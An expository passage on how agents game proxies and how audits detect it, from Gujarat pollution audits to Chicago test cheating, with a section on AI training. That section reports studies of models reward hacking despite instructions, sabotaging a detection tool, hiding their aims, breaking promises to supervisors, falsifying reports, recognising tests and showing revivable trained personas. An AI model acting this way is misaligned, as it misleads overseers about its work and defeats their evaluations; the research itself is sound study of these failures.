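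The result also depends on the principal and the agent choosing at the same time. If the principal can announce an audit rate and is certain to keep to it, the agent takes that rate as given, and Becker's condition applies again. In the example, committing to audit just over 20% of cases makes gaming unprofitable on average, so gaming falls from 5% to zero. A larger penalty also becomes useful again, because it lets the principal deter gaming with fewer audits.

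A principal can save a lot of money by committing to an audit strategy, which means announcing it and being bound by it. Suppose each undetected case of gaming costs the principal £200, and catching it reverses the loss. Without commitment, gaming and audits together cost an average of £10 per case, whereas with commitment the principal pays only to audit a fifth of the cases, or about £2 per case. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) argue in *Inspection games* that this kind of leadership applies naturally to inspections.

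A promise to audit is hard to keep because, once agents are honest, every audit costs £10 and catches nobody, so anyone looking for savings will want to cut the audit budget. Paying auditors for each catch doesn't help, because there is nobody to catch when deterrence works. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that delegates monitoring and sees only how many offenders the monitor detects. A low number may mean that thorough monitoring has deterred nearly everyone, or that the monitor hardly looked. When different amounts of monitoring would produce the same number, the authority can get the monitor to do only the smallest amount. Raising the punishment can then reduce deterrence. The authority would do better to count audits instead of offenders, if it can verify that the audits took place.

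The schedule matters too, because agents can often tell when the auditor has been. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. Suppose there is one visit a year, gaming can take place in any month, and the gain and penalty are again £100 and £400. By the paper's formula, the inspector should come in January with probability 1/16, in February with probability 1/15 if the visit is still unused, and so on. The agent can wait for the visit and game afterwards, which brings an average of £69. If the principal instead decides at random each month whether to visit, regardless of earlier visits, the agent is no longer safe after a visit, but the principal has to pay for more visits.

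*Commitment versus Flexibility* considers cases where the agent moves first, committing a breach that is visible and hard to reverse before the enforcer decides what to do. For instance, once a developer has put up an illegal building, the council must choose between demolishing it and letting it stand. A threat to demolish deters only developers who believe the council would carry it out.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

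The best evidence that audits can be made honest comes from Gujarat, India, where highly polluting factories have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence, but they were rarely checked. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although the samples and laboratory tests for a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

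Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half for a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
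- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

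Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the checks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, much as the ambulance services' recorded times had clustered at 8 minutes. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reform cut such false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

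Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed group. This is strong evidence that the reform changed auditors' behavior and did not merely attract more honest auditors. However, auditors under the reform were still not perfectly honest, since 39% of their particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same plants.

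About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group polluted less than those in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

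The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Becker's reasoning predicts this, since an honest report put a plant at much risk of closure or losing its utilities only if its pollution was far above the limit. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

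A second experiment in Gujarat shows that detection achieves little when penalties don't reliably follow. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), by the same team, reports that the regulator roughly doubled its own inspections of some plants, from two a year to four. The regulator cited those plants for more violations, but in the preliminary results their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from any sanction.

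### Why the parts of the reform can't be separated

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because their sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed.

The changes also depend on one another. Auditors who were paid more but not checked could have kept the money and carried on as before. With checks alone, plants could still have hired auditors known for leniency, so auditors would still have gained from that reputation. If auditors had been assigned at random but paid the old price, their fees would not have covered the cost of taking the samples. Even a much larger experiment might have found little effect from any of the changes if it had tested each one alone.

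Accuracy pay started a year after the other reforms. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began. This suggests that paying for accuracy had an effect of its own, although the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else may have contributed to the jump.

The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively value the benefits at $7,300. They note that the effects might weaken over time if the colleges began colluding with the auditors they checked.

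### Road audits in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java, Indonesia, that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. The suspected gamers were village officials, and the auditors were government employees. A typical village received about $8,800 and normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose some villages to be told, before construction began, that an audit was certain. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

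Olken's engineers dug holes in each finished road to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained, while other staff asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what the road had cost, allowing for ordinary losses of material, which the team had measured on test roads. He then subtracted that cost from the village's reported spending to find how much was missing. The missing share was 27.7% in villages without the promised audit and 19.2% in villages with it. The estimated reduction ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and Olken's preferred figure is about 8. Missing spending fell about as much where auditors came only after construction as where they also came during it, so the threat of the audit seems to have been enough.

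The audits also made relatives of the project's head 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials 8 points more likely, compared with an average of 30% for all households. Auditors inspected the accounts and the construction site but did not check who got the jobs. Olken tentatively interprets this as officials replacing some of the theft with nepotism. Officials may instead have hired people they trusted to build a better road, but relatives of village officials also tended to get the better-paid skilled jobs, which fits nepotism better. Either way, officials changed what they did where nobody was checking, which is a form of the output distortion seen in hospitals.

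Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for, because an audit didn't necessarily lead to punishment. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, which couldn't prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. The audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report. Olken estimates that only about 6% of the spending went missing in those villages.

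Olken also tried having villagers monitor the projects. Hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some villages also received anonymous comment forms. Neither measure significantly reduced missing spending overall. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers came to defend their own pay. They did not reduce the theft of materials, which harmed everybody a little. The comment forms reduced missing spending only where schools handed them out, which kept village officials from steering the forms to their supporters.

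### Captured auditors and reluctant principals

Audits deter gaming only if the auditor prefers reporting the truth to hiding it. An agent who would lose a £100 gain from gaming and pay a £400 penalty if reported would pay up to £500 for a clean report. If the penalty rises to £900, the agent would pay up to £1,000. Severe penalties therefore make it more important that auditors are independent. Olken worried that more audits would merely transfer money from village officials to auditors. This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale, since villages that auditors scored higher on administration also had less money missing, according to engineers' estimates.

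Most auditors outside government lack even the formal independence that the Gujarat reform introduced. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They cite research comparing credit rating agencies paid by the companies they rate with agencies paid by investors. The two kinds of agency gave different ratings to the same companies, and the difference was larger where the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

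Capture can also start with the principal. The NHS seldom audited the performance data that made its targets look successful, and Gujarat's regulator gave most audit reports only a cursory review because it did not trust them. In the inspection game, such a principal places a low value on each catch. If embarrassment cuts that value from £200 to £20, the equilibrium rate of gaming rises from 5% to 50%. If the value falls below the £10 cost of an audit, the principal stops auditing and everyone games. When the principal values catches this little, somebody else, such as a court or a legislature, needs to order the audits.

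Auditors can make audits cheaper by using patterns in the data to choose which cases to check. The World Bank's *Sifting through data to detect deliberate misreporting in pay-for-performance schemes* also suggests that audits work better when agents can't predict exactly what will trigger them.

### Capped penalties

In most workplaces the law limits how much an employer can take from an employee, and the worst realistic penalty is often dismissal. Suppose this limits L to £50 while gaming brings £100. The chance of detection must be at least 67% to deter gaming. The principal therefore has to check 83% of cases if audits find 80% of the gaming in the cases they cover, and can't deter gaming even by checking every case if audits find only 60%.

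*Deterring gaming with imperfect evaluation methods* proposes combining the proxy with evidence that the agent can't manipulate. If the agent's score drops as the evaluation improves, the drop is a sign of gaming and helps to estimate the true result. Payments based on both kinds of evidence can discourage gaming, but limited liability also restricts where this works.

The principal can also reduce the gain from gaming. If a smaller bonus cuts that gain from £100 to £25, the £50 penalty deters gaming once the chance of detection reaches 33%. This is another argument for weak incentives, and it applies wherever penalties are small and audits unreliable.

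Alternatively, the principal can give the agent more to lose. An employee who earns well above the market rate fears dismissal more than one who could easily find an equally good job. Higher pay for auditors may have helped in Gujarat for this reason, though only in combination with checks. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

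### Penalising an AI system

Becker's argument assumes an agent that expects a penalty and wants to avoid it. An AI system in training may do neither, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a monitor catches gaming with probability q, and that, compared with an honest attempt, gaming scores g more when missed and L less when caught. Training strengthens whatever scores better on average, so it tends to strengthen gaming whenever (1 − q)g − qL is positive. If a flagged attempt scores the same as an honest one, L is zero, and training favours gaming unless the monitor catches every case.

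Deterrence depends on foresight, which training of this kind lacks. In the Indonesian villages, announcing an audit was enough to change behaviour. A penalty in training works by lowering the score of attempts already made, so a penalty that never occurs has no effect on the system. This makes rare, severe penalties a poor choice. If a monitor catches 1% of gaming and the system games 50 times, there is about a 60% chance that the monitor catches none of it. Training will then have rewarded the gaming 50 times, and the habit may be well established before the first penalty. Frequent, moderate penalties avoid this problem, though they may still teach the system to hide its gaming.

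Strictly speaking, audits deter a system only if it knows about them and acts to avoid their consequences. A developer could tell a finished model that a quarter of its work will be audited, but the model has no wages or property to lose. The developer can retrain the model or withdraw it from use, but this deters the model only if its goals give it a reason to avoid either outcome. A principal who doesn't know those goals can't calculate L.

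In other respects AI developers are better placed than the principals in Gujarat and Indonesia. They can record everything a system does and have a monitor read all of it, which is rarely possible with people. No employment law limits the penalty they can apply to a system's training score. They can also have a program select cases for audit at a fixed rate, whether or not recent audits found anything, although they can still change the program. The companies that build AI systems have money and reputations to lose, so Becker's condition applies to them as directly as to a factory owner.

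## The view that the agent's motives must change

Audits and penalties don't change what the agent wants, so the principal has to keep checking. An agent that shared the true goal would have no reason to exploit a gap in the proxy, even when nobody was looking. A nurse who wants patients to recover doesn't falsify a chart just because the software allows it. The principal could then use a rougher measure, because it wouldn't need to find every loophole before the agents did.

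In Wang and Huang's model, a teacher who cares mostly about the true goal loses almost none of the value of the work, even though the test leaves out science. Measurement is still necessary, since a devoted teacher can misjudge what pupils need, but those mistakes aren't systematically concentrated in what the test leaves out.

### Knights and knaves

The philosopher David Hume advised anyone designing a government to suppose every man a knave. In the 1990s the British economist Julian Le Grand borrowed the word to describe how governments choose between treating people who work in public services as knaves, who mainly serve their own interests, and as knights, who want to help others. On Le Grand's account, the founders of Britain's post-war welfare state assumed that doctors and teachers were knights, so they gave them money and largely left them alone. The reformers of the 1980s and 1990s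 saw them as knaves and made hospitals and schools compete for funds. Most people are a mixture, as Bevan and Hood's four types of health-care provider also suggest.

Either assumption does harm when it is wrong. Knaves exploit a system built on trust, while knights who are treated as knaves may start to behave like them. Le Grand therefore favoured "robust" incentives, which lead both to do the same thing. In the 1990s, for example, some English family doctors held budgets for their patients' care and could keep what they saved, provided they spent it on services for patients. Knights had reason to save because the money improved their patients' care, and knaves because it gave them better-equipped surgeries, often in buildings the doctors owned. Such a scheme works without changing anyone's motives, so it belongs as much with mechanism design as with this view.

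### When payment displaces other motives

The fear that incentives make altruistic people self-interested has some experimental support. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports the best-known field experiment, which followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind with the children. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge 10 shekels, less than $3, for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

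Within a few weeks, about twice as many parents at the six centres were coming late as before. In week 17 the centres dropped the fine, but lateness stayed at the higher level until the study ended. There was no such rise at the comparison centres.

The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that requires no change of motive. Parents hadn't known what a centre would do about persistent lateness, and a trivial fine showed them they had nothing worse to fear. Entirely selfish parents would have reacted the same way. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and it covered only ten centres and one very small fine.

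The size of the payment seems to matter. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini gave students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Unpaid students answered about 28 correctly, those paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer about 23, and those paid a whole shekel about 35.

Evidence on blood donation also weighs against the strongest version of the claim. In 1970 the social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying donors would drive out people who gave from altruism. The economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies in 2013 and found that 18 of the 19 rewards tested had increased donations. Displacement is therefore a risk in particular cases, not a general law. A principal has most reason to worry about token payments and fines where people already behave well out of conscience. This concern applies less to Gujarat, where many auditors were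 filing false reports.

### Telling an AI model not to cheat

With an AI model, the simplest approach is to state the true goal in the instructions. METR, a research group that tests AI models, tried this in June 2025 on a task where its model usually cheated. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
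| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All the rates are multiples of five, which suggests few attempts, so the differences between wordings may be due to chance. But no wording came close to stopping the cheating.

Instructions work better when they name the exact exploit. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, including a sales job in which the model could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Telling a model not to use the relevant exploit reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had gamed little to begin with. Gaming nearly vanished in the sales job but fell much less in programming tasks that included a faulty test. Developers could rarely write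 such precise instructions, because they seldom know all the exploits in advance.

Some gaming may also occur because the agent has no honest way to finish a task. In one setting, models had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing, and some invented a summary of it. When researchers told the models to skip any task they couldn't do, the share of invented summaries fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for all the others. The instruction gave the models an acceptable alternative without changing their motives.

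Later models still cheat when told not to. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models programming tasks that they can't complete honestly. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set, even though the researchers had worded the prompts to minimise cheating. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7, so the trend isn't the same for every developer. Rogero reports that in 2026 METR found Claude Opus 4.6 trying to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one test. Some agents cheat even after mentioning, in their written reasoning, an instruction not to.

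Training may explain why instructions have so little effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first through training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger in programming, where this kind of training is common, than elsewhere.

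### Anthropic's study of learned cheating

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick was to end the test program early with the exit code that signals success, so that the tests never ran. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training, chosen because the tricks worked on them, and the model learned to use the tricks.

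As the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in other ways, although nobody had trained it to do so. When asked about its goals, the model often reasoned privately about hiding its real aims behind a reassuring answer. When researchers asked for help with a program to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. It also went along with proposals from fictional criminals. Because the researchers had supplied the tricks and picked vulnerable tasks, the study shows that learning to cheat can lead to other misconduct, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

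MacDiarmid and colleagues then compared remedies:

- Ordinary safety training, which rewards good behaviour in chat, mostly hid the problem. According to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, misconduct fell to zero in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.
- Safety training on a wider variety of situations, including agent work, was effective.
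- Preventing the model from learning to cheat in the first place also prevented the other misconduct.
- Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable cut the other misconduct by 75% to 90%, although the model still learned to cheat.

Anthropic has since begun to use the last method, inoculation prompting, to train Claude. It is the strangest of the four because it improves the model's behaviour by giving it permission to misbehave.

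### How inoculation prompting works

Two teams developed the method at the same time in 2025 and agreed on a name. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on programming problems for which every example solution was a hack that passed the visible test and failed on other inputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer identifies the bad habit that the training examples would teach.
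2. The developer adds an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the habit, such as a request for code that works only on the test provided.
3. The model trains on the same solutions as before, hacks included.
4. The developer removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.

Models trained in this way hacked less than models trained on the same solutions without the instruction. One small model was trained with each of four instructions, and with two of them it solved more problems correctly than before training, even though every solution it trained on was a hack. It had apparently learned to write working code and follow the required format without picking up the habit of hacking. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from changing the prompt.

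Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose an explanation based on surprise. Training changes a model most when an example differs from what the model would have produced. In the simplest case, a choice between two options, the push towards the right option is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a model would answer a question in Spanish 1% of the time, and the training example is in Spanish. The push is then proportional to 0.99. If the prompt says to answer in Spanish, p may already be 0.95, which reduces the push to about a twentieth of that. Training then does little to make the model more inclined to speak Spanish in general.

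Tan and colleagues tested this with examples written in Spanish, all in capital letters. A model trained with an instruction to speak Spanish later answered in English, often in capitals, while one trained with an instruction to use capitals later answered in Spanish with normal capitalization. In another experiment, they taught a model to associate one invented character with Spanish and another with capitals. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. This supports the idea that an instruction works only if it makes the habit less surprising.

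MacDiarmid and colleagues offer a related explanation for the wider misconduct. A model is trained on much text in which people who cheat are also dishonest in other ways, so if it cheats against its instructions, further training may strengthen a generally dishonest character. Cheating no longer suggests a bad character when the instructions allow it, much as bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar at work.

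The method has practical limits. Developers need to know the bad habit beforehand, and small changes in wording can matter. When Wichers and colleagues tried to reduce a model's tendency to agree with users' wrong answers, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Early experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave when asked.

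### Habits tied to particular contexts

An inoculated model may also learn to misbehave only when something in its prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, along with many harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those answers. The researchers then trained ten more copies with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. This training largely suppressed the behaviour in nine of them when the later prompt contained no instruction. But when the researchers restored the training instruction, these nine models called themselves Hitler almost every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the behaviour back.

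A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts would miss this, and listing every possible trigger is impractical. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that most strongly revive a suppressed behaviour put the model in an internal state close to the one the training instruction produced, which partly explains their effect. This similarity may help developers predict triggers, but only if they already know which behaviour they suppressed.

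The problem can occur without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. The model gave almost no harmful answers to standard questions, but it gave harmful answers 22% of the time when the prompt asked it to format the answer like code.

Anthropic's version may leave less of this residue because its models learn from their own attempts and write out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues found that both features help. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for false answers. When they later repeated the instruction, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on examples that included reasoning lowered the rate from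 18.4% to 3.1%. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, and most of the habits they trained were worse than cheating on a test, so the rates may not apply to Anthropic's training.

### Wanting the reward or wanting the task done

A model that never cheats may behave well only because its grader, the program that scores its work, rewards good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that pursues the grader's approval acts just like one that pursues the developer's goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish these motives by changing what a model believes the grader rewards. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour follows such beliefs.

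One experiment used a harmless choice in programming, whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts from which it would learn that the grader prefers single marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers calculated

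gap = R(grader prefers single, leadership double) − R(grader prefers double, leadership single),

where R is the share of programs that use single marks. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with the leadership. Setting the two against each other matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that everyone else likes it too.

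To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had learned to please, though the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. Learning to reward hack had apparently made both models more responsive to graders in general.

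The main results come from four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They belong to a version of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. As reinforcement learning went on, the models sided with the grader more often, while their choices between other parties changed little. The researchers then gave the earliest and latest checkpoints a choice between honesty and success. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

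| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint was far more willing to lie when it believed that lying would be rewarded. A test that rewarded honesty would still make it look like the more honest of the two checkpoints, since it broke only 9% of its promises. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

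These results come from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. In two of the four main sets of tasks, the rise in reward-seeking was smaller and less certain. The training on invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Still, the researchers checked several other explanations, such as better recall of the documents by later checkpoints, and found that none accounted for the trend.

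### Motives under assessment

The July 2026 study relied on implanted beliefs because models often recognise more direct tests. When the prompt simply stated the grader's preference, one model called it a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Another decided to side with the user, as a loyal model would, but did so because it expected graders to reward that, which is the motive the test was meant to detect.

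Models don't always write such reasoning down. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues rarely saw a model remark that it might be in a test, but they could read only part of most models' reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. They also warn that a more capable model might notice implanted beliefs and act accordingly.

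Further training doesn't easily solve this. If the grader scores accurately, a model motivated by approval and a model motivated by getting the task done receive the same score, so training doesn't favour one over the other. Penalising a model that fails a test of motives may only teach it what the testers look for, much as training against a monitor may teach a model to hide its cheating.

Employers have a milder version of the same problem, since an applicant who knows that a hospital wants compassionate nurses will try to seem compassionate. But the hospital can watch how a nurse behaves over years, including when the nurse doesn't expect anyone to check. An AI developer has to decide whether to release a model after a much shorter period, based largely on tests that the model may recognise as tests. The test result is itself a proxy, and a developer who keeps adjusting models until they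 pass is optimising for that proxy.

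## Can gaming be told apart from real success and honest failure?

Audits, penalties and repairs to a faulty proxy all depend on someone recognising gaming, and the proxy alone seldom reveals it. A class's test scores may jump because the teacher taught well or because the teacher altered the answer sheets. An AI agent may report an unfinished job as finished because it cheated or because it made a mistake. A check that can't distinguish these cases will flag good teachers along with cheats, and investigators will soon stop taking its flags seriously.

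### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Every spring in the 1990s, nearly all elementary pupils in Chicago's public schools took a multiple-choice test. From 1996, schools with low reading scores risked probation, and pupils in some grades needed a minimum score to move up. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) used pupils' answers to every question from 1993 to 2000 to look for two signs that teachers or administrators had altered the answer sheets.

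One sign of cheating is a jump in test scores that later vanishes. Pupils keep most of what they learn, but they learn nothing from having their answers altered, so a class that gains a lot in the year of the cheating should gain little, or fall back, the year after.

The other sign is a strange pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to give each answer, based on past scores and background, and then measured four kinds of departure from this:

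- **Identical blocks:** many pupils give the same answers to a run of consecutive questions. Filling in the same run on every sheet is the quickest way to cheat.
- **Overall agreement:** pupils' answers are too alike across the whole test, as they may be if a teacher takes care to alter scattered questions.
- **Uneven agreement:** pupils agree closely on a few questions and no more than usual on the rest.
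- **Hard right, easy wrong:** pupils miss easy questions but get difficult ones right, compared with others who have the same total score.

Some honest classes will show both signs by chance, but their number can be estimated. Suppose there are 4,000 classes. Among those with ordinary answers, 5% have a jump that vanishes, and among those with ordinary scores, 5% have strange answers. If the two signs are unrelated in honest classes, about 10 classes should show both by chance (4,000 × 0.05 × 0.05). If 210 classes show both, about 200 of them probably cheated. Jacob and Levitt's actual estimate also allowed for some correlation between the signs in honest classes.

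Jacob and Levitt found evidence of cheating in about 200 classes a year, or 4% to 5% of the total. The true figure is probably higher, because their method can't detect a teacher who gives pupils extra time, and it missed many cases of moderate cheating when they altered some answers themselves as a test. Two other checks suggest that the cheating it does find is real. When they shuffled pupils at random into imaginary classes, the method found little cheating. After the 1996 reforms, estimated cheating rose sharply in classes with many low-achieving pupils, where teachers had most to fear, but not in other classes.

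The calculation estimates how many classes cheated but doesn't show which ones did. In the example, nobody can tell which 10 of the 210 suspects are innocent.

### The 2002 retest

Arne Duncan, who ran the school system, read this research and invited the two economists to help choose classes for retesting in spring 2002. Three to four weeks after the original test, specially trained district staff gave pupils a different version of it and guarded the answer sheets closely (Jacob and Levitt 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). A retest like this works however the teacher cheated, because altered sheets, leaked questions and whispered hints don't help when outsiders give a different version of the test.

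The budget allowed at most 120 retests, although about 200 classes were thought to cheat each year. Jacob and Levitt still used 41 of the 117 places on classes they did not suspect. They had to choose without knowing whether the gains would last, since the next year's scores didn't exist yet. The table shows the reading results, on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year:

| Group | Classes | Gain on the original test | Change on the retest |
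|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tip-offs | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers ("good teachers") | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Random selection (reading and maths combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The unsuspected classes rule out two innocent explanations for the suspect classes' lower scores on the retest. The random classes lost only 2.3 points, so the larger drops weren't due to pupils trying less hard after staff told them that the retest wouldn't affect them. Nor were they due to the tendency of unusually high scores to fall back, because the good teachers' classes kept their gains. None of the good teachers' classes lost more than 7 points in reading, while over 80% of the most suspect classes did.

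Looking only for big jumps in scores would miss the suspicious classes without large gains. On the original test, their pupils seemed to have made slightly more progress than the city average. On the retest, their gain for the year was only 7.8 points, about half the usual amount, which suggests that cheating had hidden poor teaching.

The method also made mistakes. In maths, the most suspect classes lost 10.7 points on the retest but kept a gain of 19.3, above the city average of 16.9. Jacob and Levitt think they had included some good teachers by selecting classes with large gains. They may also have missed some cheats, since none of the four classes in the tip-off group had looked suspicious enough for the first two groups in the table. Four classes are too few to prove much, but colleagues may notice cheating that leaves little trace in the data.

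The retest showed which signs deserved the most weight. Classes in the top 1% for "hard right, easy wrong" lost about 10 points more than other classes. The gap was 5 to 6 points for overall agreement and only 3 or 4 for identical blocks, although these look the most damning of the four. Uneven agreement predicted almost nothing. Jacob and Levitt had weighted all four equally, and without the retest they would have had no good reason to change that.

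The district then investigated 29 classes with especially large losses. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which it had disciplined anyone for this kind of cheating.

### Ranking agents when nobody can retest

Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over, pays private insurers more for members with more diagnoses. Some insurers report illnesses that their members don't have, a practice called upcoding. But an insurer that reports many cases of diabetes may have sicker members, and the government can't easily re-examine them all.

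Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, prove that such reports can't reveal how willing an insurer is to game. They can, under strong assumptions, reveal which of two insurers is more willing. In the model, an insurer whose members have a true illness rate of d\* chooses the rate d that it reports so as to maximise

R(d) − λ · c(d − d\*).

R is the payment, and c is the downside of exaggerating, such as the effort of producing evidence or the risk of a penalty. λ is the weight the insurer gives to c, so an insurer with a low λ is more willing to game the system.

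The government sees d but not d\*. A reported rate of 14% could come from an honest insurer with a true rate of 14%, or from a brazen one with no ill members at all. The data therefore set only a lower limit on λ, and ranking insurers by that limit can go badly wrong. Suppose the payment equals the reported rate and the cost is the square of the exaggeration. Each insurer then exaggerates by 1/(2λ):

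| | λ | True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | 10 | 5% | 10% |
| Insurer B | 30 | 12% | 13.7% |

A exaggerates by three times as much as B, but an auditor who prioritizes the highest reported rate or the lowest limit on λ will audit B first.

The solution is to compare what the two insurers would report about the same people. If both had members with a true rate of 12%, A would report 17% and B 13.7%. A would also report more than B at any other true rate, so the auditor can rank the insurers without knowing the true rate. Since nobody can observe the same patients with both insurers at once, Chang and colleagues compare similar patients, using statistical methods for estimating a treatment's effects from records.

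In simulations with 20 agents whose populations differed greatly, seven audits guided by the best version of this method found an average of 86% of the five worst gamers. A standard outlier-detection method found 52%. Ranking agents by what they reported was worse than choosing at random when the populations differed most. This method lost its advantage when all the agents had similar populations.

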